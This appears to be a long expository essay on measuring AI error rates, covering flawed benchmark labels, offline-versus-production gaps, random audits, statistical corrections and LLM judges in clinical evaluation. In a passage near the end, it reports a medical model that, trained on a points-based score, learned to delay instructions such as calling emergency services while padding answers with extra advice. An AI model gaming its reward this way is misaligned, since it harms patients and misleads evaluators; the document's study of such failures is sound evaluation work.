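A user who explains what went wrong provides much better evidence than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real chatbot conversations, but first had to remove those that were only about personal preference. In one conversation, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan dish. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the corrections should apply to everyone asking the same question. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them.

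The remaining complaints helped other models repair the answers. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. These figures are approximate because an automated judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human checkers on real conversations was low (a kappa of only 0.24). On answers where the researchers had planted a known error, the kappa was 0.81, and seeing the complaint still raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

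*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), an earlier paper, was less encouraging. It found that using what users complained about improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the usual scoring method may partly explain this. They gave an automated judge pairs of answers to the planted errors in which only the answer written with the user's feedback had fixed the mistake. For the large model's answers, the judge preferred the corrected one only 55% of the time. An evaluator who relied on that judge might have concluded that the users' corrections were mostly noise.

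## How well test-set scores match results in use

Curated test sets can mislead too. A score predicts how a system will perform in use only if the labels are right, the cases resemble real work and the scoring covers what users need. Researchers have found serious faults in all three, including in test sets that experts had checked.

### Wrong and missing reference labels

One way to test reference labels is to review them as if a model had produced them. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022) did this for entity linking, in which software finds names in a text and links each to the right Wikipedia page. They ran two models on eight widely used datasets. Online workers then saw either a model's links or the original human labels, and kept, changed or removed each one.

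The workers approved the models' links about as often as they approved the original labels, and sometimes more often. Depending on the dataset, 10% to 70% of the approved links were missing from the original labels. Ordinary scoring requires an exact match with those labels, so it would count these links as errors.

Approval doesn't prove a link was right. Only one worker checked each document for each model, and the proposed links were already on screen. Seeing them first probably raised the approval rates through anchoring. But workers saw the original labels in the same way, so the comparison between models and labels is more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Workers also couldn't add names, so the study can't show which names the models and the original annotators all missed.

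Missing labels are a bigger problem for free text. Developers often score AI systems that review scientific papers by how closely their comments match those of human reviewers. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) examined the human reviews of 3,900 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences and sorted the comments into 23 subcategories. A single reviewer covered 5.1 of these on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2, or 40%. A valid AI comment in any of the remaining subcategories has no human comment to match. AI comments on subjects that the human reviewers hadn't covered got systematically lower scores.

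The human reviewers were also sometimes wrong. When a reviewer disagreed with the paper's authors or with another reviewer, Deng and colleagues used the meta-review, a summary that accompanies the conference's decision, to judge who was right. By this measure, 37% of reviews contained a mistake that the authors had disputed, and 8% contained one that another reviewer had contradicted. These figures are approximate, because language models identified the conflicts and a meta-review is only a rough guide to who was right. Their benchmark drops the mistaken comments and scores an AI review only in subcategories that the human reviewers covered. This removes the unfair penalties but leaves more than half of the subcategories unscored for a typical paper.

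Exams written by experts also contain wrong answers. Developers use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to compare leading models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. In a broader check, *HLE-Verified* (2026), experts confirmed 668 questions and repaired 1,143, though a repair didn't necessarily change the answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the repairs, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index of model performance.

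In programming, automated tests often take the place of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and succeeds if its change passes tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to solutions that had leaked into training data.

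At least six engineers looked for faulty tests in each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case, a correct solution would fail unless it included a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for additional fixes that the description left out.

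OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The highest pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

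### Why rechecking only the failures inflates a score

OpenAI's 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that its engineers checked. The 82 or so faulty problems make up 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The engineers didn't check the other 362, so the audit couldn't have found any tests there that accepted bad solutions.

Checking the failures first is natural, because a model with a good answer loses credit when the label is wrong. But a wrong label can also give a model credit for a bad answer. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and 50 of the labels are wrong. With only two possible answers, the model gets credit when it and the label are both right or both wrong. The score therefore depends on how often they are wrong together:

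| | Both wrong on 5 questions | Both wrong on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the original labels | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| Score after rechecking only the failures | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| Score after rechecking every question | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels, the model and the labels will both be wrong on about five questions, and rechecking the failures brings the score close to its true value. But people and models tend to fail on the same difficult questions. If both are wrong on 30 questions, the original score is one point too high and the partial recheck makes it three points too high. Rechecking only the failures can never lower the score, because it gives the model credit for the 20 good answers that had counted as failures but leaves in the 30 bad answers that had counted as correct.

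Comparisons between models also become unfair if a company rechecks only the questions its own model failed, because a competitor that lost credit on other mislabelled questions doesn't get that credit back.

Using several companies' models to find suspicious labels reduces that advantage. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Yue and Vance, who ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. They found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions. The full set may contain more, because a wrong key that the models also chose would probably not have led to a dispute.

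### Rib fractures missing from the radiology report

Both the choice of test cases and the reference labels made an AI system's accuracy hard to judge at a hospital in Taiwan. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system that looks for rib fractures on chest X-rays. On a test set of 262 images, the system detected 89.5% of fracture cases, and 96.6% of its warnings were correct. The researchers then ran it for three months on X-rays from the emergency department without showing clinicians the results. Measured against the radiologists' reports, it detected 74.5% of fracture cases, and only 24.2% of its warnings were correct.

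The mix of cases explains most of the fall in the share of warnings that were correct. Fractures clearly dominated the test set, although the published count of 257 in 262 images can't be quite right, because it leaves only five images without a fracture and the system raised eight false alarms. In the emergency department, only 2.8% of cases had a fracture. The false-alarm rate there was 6.7%, so even if the system had still detected 89.5% of fractures, only about 28% of its warnings would have been correct.

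The lower detection rate needs a different explanation. Huang and colleagues had divided their development data by image rather than by patient, and they acknowledge that similar images of one patient may have made the early results too optimistic. The labels also differed, because an expert had marked the fractures in the test images, whereas in the emergency department a fracture counted only if the radiologist's report mentioned it.

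Huang and colleagues checked 11 of the apparent false alarms against CT scans from the same visit, and the scans confirmed a fracture in seven. Counting those seven as correct would barely change the share of correct warnings. If the same proportion of all 1,357 apparent false alarms were correct, the share would rise to about 72%. There is no good way to choose between these estimates, because the researchers selected the 11 cases for having a CT scan and for their clinical relevance.

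Huang and colleagues write that counting the confirmed fractures would also modestly raise the detection rate. But this would again mean rechecking only the apparent failures, because nobody rechecked the 18,972 cases in which neither the AI nor the report mentioned a fracture. If 200 of those patients had a fracture, the detection rate would be about 56%, even with the seven confirmed cases counted in the AI's favour. The researchers kept the original reports as their standard, partly because changing the standard afterwards could bias the results.

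### Test cases and everyday work

A test case also stops resembling real use if its solution gets into training data. SWE-bench Verified draws on public projects, so a model may have seen the original fixes in training, which can't happen with a new bug. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For some problems, each model could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the description. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added this parameter.

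Even a private test set drawn from a company's own work can be a poor guide to results in use. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment on code and drafts the requested change, called a patch. For the offline test, senior engineers selected 206 comments that gave clear instructions and that a programmer had addressed accurately. The AI's patch counted as correct only if the resulting file exactly matched the programmer's.

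In production, an AI classifier flagged comments that seemed to call for a change. The system showed the code's author a draft of the change if it passed automatic checks or a reviewer approved it. Meta recorded how often authors applied the drafts.

| Model | Exact match offline | Applied, as a share of comments calling for a change | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
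| Llama trained on 2,900 examples | 63.1% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama trained on 64,000 examples | 68.0% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The best model exactly matched the programmer's file in about two-thirds of the test cases, but in production authors applied its patches for only a fifth of comments. The production figure is lower even though exact match is a harsh standard that rejects a good patch for using a different variable name. Maddila and colleagues call the exact-match rate a lower bound on accuracy. Everyday comments were probably less clear than those selected for the test set. The production figure is also imperfect, because an author may ignore a correct patch and write their own, and Meta's tracking missed some patches that authors copied and then reworked.

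The offline test ranked the three models in the right order but predicted the size of the improvement poorly. Between GPT-4o and the best Llama model, the match rate rose by about 15%, while the share of comments with an applied patch nearly doubled. Some of that increase could have other causes, because Meta introduced the models one after another between November 2024 and March 2025 instead of assigning them at random. The offline differences are also uncertain, since GPT-4o and the first Llama model differed by only eight cases out of 206. Maddila and colleagues caution that the results may not apply outside Meta and cover only comments that a code change can resolve.

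### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Scoring can also leave out something users need. For example, OpenAI's offline evaluations of GPT-4o had no questions about sycophancy. Maintainers of a software project want code that does more than pass its tests, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

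Maintainers' decisions are also somewhat inconsistent. The reviewers were also given 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

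Reviewers rejected some of the patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests don't measure. They rejected others for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, failures that the tests had missed.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The review was also somewhat artificial, because maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, were looking at old problems, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models it included. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models.

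METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on how often the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewing for METR looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found valid patches for only one of them. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of all 500 problems are faulty. But a patch that fails a faulty test may still be bad, and 27 problems are too few to rule out a wrongful rejection rate of nearly one in five.

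Scoring only one attempt at each question can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. A drop of about this size is expected, since a model that is right 96% of the time will get four unrelated tries all right only 85% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who needs every invoice in a batch read correctly. Neither figure estimates the error rate in everyday use, because the prompts were chosen so that a failure would be surprising.

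### Finding and fixing the faults

Supporters of curated test sets can reply that people could find these faults because the cases are fixed and open to inspection. Anyone can look up the problem whose tests demand `get_annotation`, see what is wrong and correct it, and developers can then rescore earlier models. By contrast, a fault in a review record, such as an omission that a doctor overlooked, usually leaves no trace.

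Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that published scores should be trusted only after inspection, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, developers would publish audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

AI is making such audits easier. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken. Engineers reviewing the same 286 tasks marked 249. The engineers found weak tests, which can inflate scores, in 9.4% of the full set, while the agent-based review found them in only 4.1%. Relying on agents could therefore leave many of these faults in place.

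Faults can go unnoticed for a long time even when the test cases are open to inspection. OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores for 18 months despite careful checking at the start. Publishing the cases also makes it easier for solutions to leak into training data. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, and has also called for privately written ones, which outsiders would find harder to inspect. Meta hasn't released its 206 cases. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about a fifth of their prompts.

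Inspecting a test set is better for finding wrong labels than for showing whether the test predicts results in use. Rereading Meta's 206 cases would not have shown that authors would apply patches for only a fifth of comments. Meta had to deploy the system to learn that, and METR had to ask maintainers what they would accept.

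## The case for combining the two: random audits, blind review and statistical correction

The third position keeps the everyday review record but sets aside a small part of the work for measurement. Most reviewers keep looking for errors where errors are likely, while a few check randomly chosen cases with more time and better evidence. Facebook was already separating these jobs in 2020. Its reviewers enforced the site's rules, but the company also sent them a sample of content to estimate prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules.

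### Random audits of unreviewed outputs

In the example where a company reviews only its 2,000 least confident outputs, it finds 300 errors there and knows nothing about the other 8,000. To fill the gap, it can have a computer draw 400 of the 8,000 at random and give them to experts, along with the original evidence. The experts should find about ten errors, or 2.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the outputs gives

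0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%

The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 6.6%. Before the audit, the company could say only that the error rate was between 3% and 83%. The combined estimate is also more precise than one based on 400 outputs drawn from all 10,000, which would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Matching its precision that way would take about 1,200 checks. The targeted reviewers have already counted the errors in the group where they are most common, so the audit only has to cover the rest.

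This saving disappears if the targeted reviewers are careless. If they caught only 40% of the 300 errors, they would record 120, and the estimate would drop to 3.2% even with a perfect audit of the other 8,000. Auditors should therefore also check a sample of the outputs those reviewers approved.

Missing evidence can also spoil an audit. Suppose the outputs are clinical notes, the recordings for 40 of the 400 no longer exist, and the experts find nine errors in the other 360. The overall estimate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 12.8%, depending on how many of those 40 notes contain errors. Replacing them with notes that still have recordings would hide the problem, because the two groups may have different error rates. A hospital that deletes recordings after sign-off would need to draw its audit sample before deleting them and keep the recordings for the sampled notes.

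### Blind second review

Reviewing every output doesn't remove the need for an audit. In the first example, reviewers saw all 10,000 outputs, overrode 295 and approved 9,705. A second group could judge 100 of the overrides and 500 of the approvals, drawn at random and mixed together, without seeing the AI's answer or the first verdict. They should find that the AI was wrong in about 68% of the overrides and 3.1% of the approvals. The error rate is then

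0.0295 × 0.68 + 0.9705 × 0.031 ≈ 5%

with a margin of about 1.5 points. The same sample also reveals the first reviewers' detection rate. They overrode errors amounting to 2% of outputs, out of a total of 5%, so they caught about 40%.

Rechecking only the overrides, where the reviewer and the AI disagreed, would confirm more errors per hour but give an estimated error rate of 2%. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn of the same problem when clinicians settle only the cases that an automated judge marks as uncertain, because "a judge cannot refer failures it does not recognize".

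Hiding the AI's answer is easy when reviewers label a scan, but harder when they judge a drafted note, because they have to read it. As a compromise, a reviewer can listen to the recording and write down what the note must contain before opening the draft. When clinicians are compared with a judge, Abou Mrad and colleagues want several clinicians to apply the same criteria separately, without seeing the judge's score, its confidence or one another's ratings. They also want the original ratings kept after the clinicians resolve their disagreements.

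Blind reviewers still make mistakes, and false alarms matter most when few outputs are wrong. If reviewers detect 90% of errors but wrongly reject 3% of correct outputs, they will report an error rate of 7.4% when the true rate is 5%. Having a second expert examine everything they reject would remove the false alarms and lower the estimate to 4.5%. This is closer but still slightly too low, because nobody has checked the accepted outputs for missed errors.

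### Seeded errors and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Another approach is to measure the reviewers' mistakes and correct for them. Rearranging the earlier formula for the override rate gives the true error rate:

*e* = (override rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. In the running example, it gives

(0.0295 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0195 ÷ 0.39 = 5%

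To measure the detection rate, someone copies correct outputs, plants one error in each copy and adds the copies to the review queue unmarked. The software must cancel each copy after the verdict so that it can't reach a patient or customer. If reviewers reject 40 of 100 such copies, their detection rate is about 40%. Measuring specificity requires mixing outputs known to be correct into the same queue.

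The correction is very sensitive to both rates. With the same override rate of 2.95%, it gives these results:

| Detection rate used | False-alarm rate used | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 1% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 3% | Below zero |

The case in the second row could easily happen. If the planted errors are cruder than real ones, reviewers will catch more of them, and the company will conclude that its AI makes fewer mistakes than it does. An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate even more, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

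Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. They wrote it for language models acting as judges, but it works for people too. If *o* is the override rate among *n* outputs, *m*₁ the number of seeded errors and *m*₀ the number of known correct outputs, then

variance of *e* ≈ [*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *e*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *e*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*d* − *f*)²

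and the 95% margin is about twice the square root of the variance. With 100 seeded errors and 1,000 known correct outputs, the margin is 2.1 points. About half of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, a third from the detection rate, and only a sixth from the 10,000 real outputs, so collecting more of the ordinary record would barely help. Lee and colleagues suggest testing about ten cases of each kind first, then dividing the rest to make the interval as short as possible. Here that would mean nearly four known correct outputs for each seeded error.

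But if experts find the known correct outputs by carefully checking about 1,050 random outputs, they have already measured the error rate to within 1.3 points and don't need the correction. An existing curated test set could supply them instead, provided its cases resemble current work. Rechecking overrides takes even less work. If a blind check of 100 overrides shows that 68% were real errors, reviewers caught errors amounting to 2% of outputs. Dividing that 2% by the 40% detection rate gives an error rate of 5%, without a separate false-alarm rate.

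Dividing by *d* − *f* also means that the correction works badly for weak reviewers. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes how the job site used a language model to classify about 4,000 records of poor job recommendations and estimate what share it could fix using work-experience information that its system could already represent. The model put the share at 56.4%. People checked about 100 records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, which moved the estimate to 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. The corrected estimate was still imprecise, but it showed how little could be concluded from the original 56.4%. Indeed used the result to help decide to go ahead, but didn't treat it as an exact threshold.

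Seeding errors can also change the reviewer behaviour it is used to measure. Adding 500 errors to 10,000 outputs would raise the share of errors in the queue from 5% to about 10%, which would probably make reviewers more watchful, as in the field experiment by Epping and colleagues. A company could instead add only 100 per 10,000 outputs, which would raise the share to about 6%, and combine several months of results, but it would then have to assume that reviewers' attention hadn't changed much over those months.

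### Detection rates borrowed from another version

Reusing an old detection rate for a new system avoids new checks but can give a misleading error rate. Suppose a new version makes 600 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 500, but the errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 25% of them. The override rate falls to 2.44%. Correcting it with the old detection rate of 40% gives an estimated error rate of 3.7%. The new version then appears to have improved on the previous error rate of 5%, although its true error rate is 6%.

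Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two AI judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions with known correct answers. The judges were fairly consistent across the two models on mathematics, but on biology one judge's *d* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models made the biology comparison confidently rank the wrong model first.

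In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction could be worse than no correction. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *d* − *f* separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample may not detect an important difference. A company that follows this advice loses much of the saving from sharing, at least until it has shown that the rates are stable.

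### Comparing what two reviewers find

Two reviewers can provide an estimate of the errors that both missed without anyone planting errors. Biologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose two people separately check the same outputs. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, 50 must be half of the total, so

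total errors ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together, the reviewers found 80 different errors out of an estimated 100, so about 20 remain undetected. With counts this small, the estimated total has a margin of error of about 15 either way.

The method requires that an error found by one reviewer be no more or less likely than any other error to be found by the second. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are actually 180 errors, 60 easy and 120 hard. The first reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 60% and 12%. Their lists will again contain about 60 and 50 errors, with about 30 in common, and the formula will again give 100. The 80 errors missing from that estimate are mostly hard ones that neither reviewer noticed.

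This problem is probably common. Epping and colleagues point out that labellers who work under the same conditions can develop the same biases, so their errors become correlated. The dictation study described earlier is a real example with two careful lists. Both annotators found 171 errors, and another 158 were found by only one of them. However those 158 were divided between the two, the formula gives an estimate of at most about 37 errors that both missed. That estimate may be right for misheard words that are clear on the recording, but it could be far too low for words that nobody could make out.

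False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each reviewer also lists 20 correct outputs as errors, with none in common, the formula gives 187 instead of 100, so someone must confirm the listed errors before comparing the lists. The reviewers must also work separately, because a second reviewer who has seen the first list will find more of the same errors, which will lower the estimate.

Facebook built a more elaborate version, called CLARA, for content review. It uses overlapping verdicts, and scores from machine-learning models where available, to estimate each reviewer's error rates, the likely answer for each item and the overall prevalence. It requests another review only when confidence in the answer is too low. The company says this can reduce the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with a majority vote. But it observed that people's mistakes often depend on how difficult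 an item is, and in 2020 it was still working on a version that allowed for this.

### Correcting an automated judge with a human sample

An automated judge can check far more outputs than people can, but its error count will usually be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to correct it. The judge scores every output, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample shows how far the judge's total is likely to be off:

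estimated error rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 500, blind reviewers find that 5% are wrong, while the judge flags 3.2% of the same sample. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 3% + (5% − 3.2%) = 4.8%.

The human labels already give an estimate of 5%, so the judge is useful only if it makes that estimate more precise. That depends on whether it flags the same outputs as the reviewers. The reviewers found 25 errors in the sample, and the judge flagged 16 outputs. If 12 of those 16 are among the 25 errors, the combined estimate has a margin of error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. The 500 labels with the judge are then as precise as about 680 without it. If only two are among the errors, the margin grows to 2.4 points, and the company would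 do better to ignore the judge.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses that problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the judge. A useless judge gets a weight near zero. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that, with the best weight and many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example with 12 shared errors, the correlation is 0.58, so the judge saves about a third of the labels. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%.

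Gao and colleagues tested the method on six collections of machine translations that people had already scored. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores, estimated the difference between two translation systems, and compared the estimate with the full data. For one language-model judge, intervals based on its scores alone were very narrow but contained the right answer only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Adding a small human sample brought the rate close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

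The method is less reliable when the human sample is very small. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual test then too often showed differences that didn't exist, and they suggest a permutation test as a safer alternative. At an error rate of 5%, a company that labelled only 50 outputs would be correcting its judge based on two or three errors. The correction also assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewers label it correctly. If blind reviewers miss half of the errors, the estimate will leave out those errors too.

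Researchers disagree about when to use prediction-powered inference rather than Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of errors differs between the labelled cases and the new ones, as long as the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can give wrong results when the two sets differ in this way. But Fiedler's results show that it is risky to assume the judge's rates stay the same across systems. A company auditing a live system can usually draw a fresh random sample, which removes the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ also held up better than Rogan–Gladen in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was weak.

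### What clinical judges miss

How many human labels an LLM judge can save depends on which errors it detects, and in medicine the results are mixed at best. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was correct and the other had a single planted error. They tested eight versions of a judge that read each note with the transcript of the consultation. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

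Asking the judges to check for completeness barely helped. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to examine. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. A cheaper version that used a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox's team uses such judges in its own evaluation work, so it had little reason to understate how well they perform.

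The settings that Fox and colleagues chose on their constructed notes also failed to carry over to real notes from commercial scribes, so rates measured on planted errors may not be suitable for correcting live results. Fox and colleagues also note that in the earlier simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. Physicians may still miss different errors than the judges do, which would be a reason to combine them.

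Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of software that helps doctors treat children. Judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A company that rewrites its judge's prompt therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates again.

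A judge that agrees with clinicians on 90% of notes can still miss every unsafe one, as the constructed example earlier shows. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this problem in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which compared six AI models with experts on German clinical texts. In letters to cancer patients, the models caught between 13% and 90% of harmful errors, depending on the model and prompt. The combination that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, so a hospital that chose its judge by agreement would have rejected it. When the models compared pairs of discharge summaries, reversing the order changed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts.

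Other studies are more favourable. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge of answers to surgical patients' questions agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. That is strong agreement, though the task had clear categories. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that a judge agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of answers and gave top marks to an inaccurate answer in only two of 1,200 cases. Those 1,200 cases include all the accurate answers, so the error rate on inaccurate answers alone would be higher. If only ten answers had been inaccurate, the judge would have given top marks to a fifth of them.

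Better evidence can make LLM judges considerably more accurate. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Six judges assessed the faulty records and the correct originals. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and no larger a share of the faulty ones. When they saw the full record, including the data the hospital system returned, their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 75 percentage points.

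Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations judges gave when they approved a record with a misreported clinical value. In nine, the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the patient's record but still called the agent's work safe. Combining all six judges helped only slightly because they tended to miss the same errors. Adding a program that checked fixed rules, such as whether the agent had looked up a required test, raised the detection rate from 87% with a majority vote of the judges to 97%. The 97% figure is probably optimistic because the program's rules closely matched several kinds of planted error. The experiment also couldn't measure the program's false alarms, because every correct record had already passed the same program.

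### When the judge has already chosen the system

A company may use a judge to choose between prompts or to train a model, and then want to use the same judge to show that the winner is good. The problem is that choosing the version with the fewest flags favours errors that the judge can't see. Suppose a judge catches 80% of false statements in clinical notes and 5% of omissions:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
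|---|---|---|
| False statements | 300 | 150 |
| Omissions | 200 | 400 |
| All errors | 500 | 550 |
| Errors the judge flags | 250 | 140 |

The judge's count has almost halved, so the team adopts the new prompt, even though it makes more errors than the old one. Correcting the count with the judge's catch rate on the old prompt would not help. The judge caught half of the old prompt's errors, so the team would estimate that the new prompt makes 280. The team could discover the problem only by having people label the new prompt's notes.

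Abou Mrad and colleagues describe two cases of this kind. In one, developers trained a medical model on a score that added up points for separate items. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. On physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In the other case, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

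A judge can also guide selection informally, as when a team member looks at its scores and decides to keep the higher-scoring version. Abou Mrad and colleagues conclude that a judge that guided a change should not supply the only evidence for the result. The blinded comparison on withheld cases described earlier would supply independent evidence. In one review they cite, experts did not check the judge in 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges.

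The judge can still contribute to a release decision if people measure its errors on the version up for release. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test that estimates the judge's detection and false-alarm rates on a small set with human labels, then allows for the uncertainty in those rates when deciding whether the system passes. This limits the chance of approving a system that should have failed.

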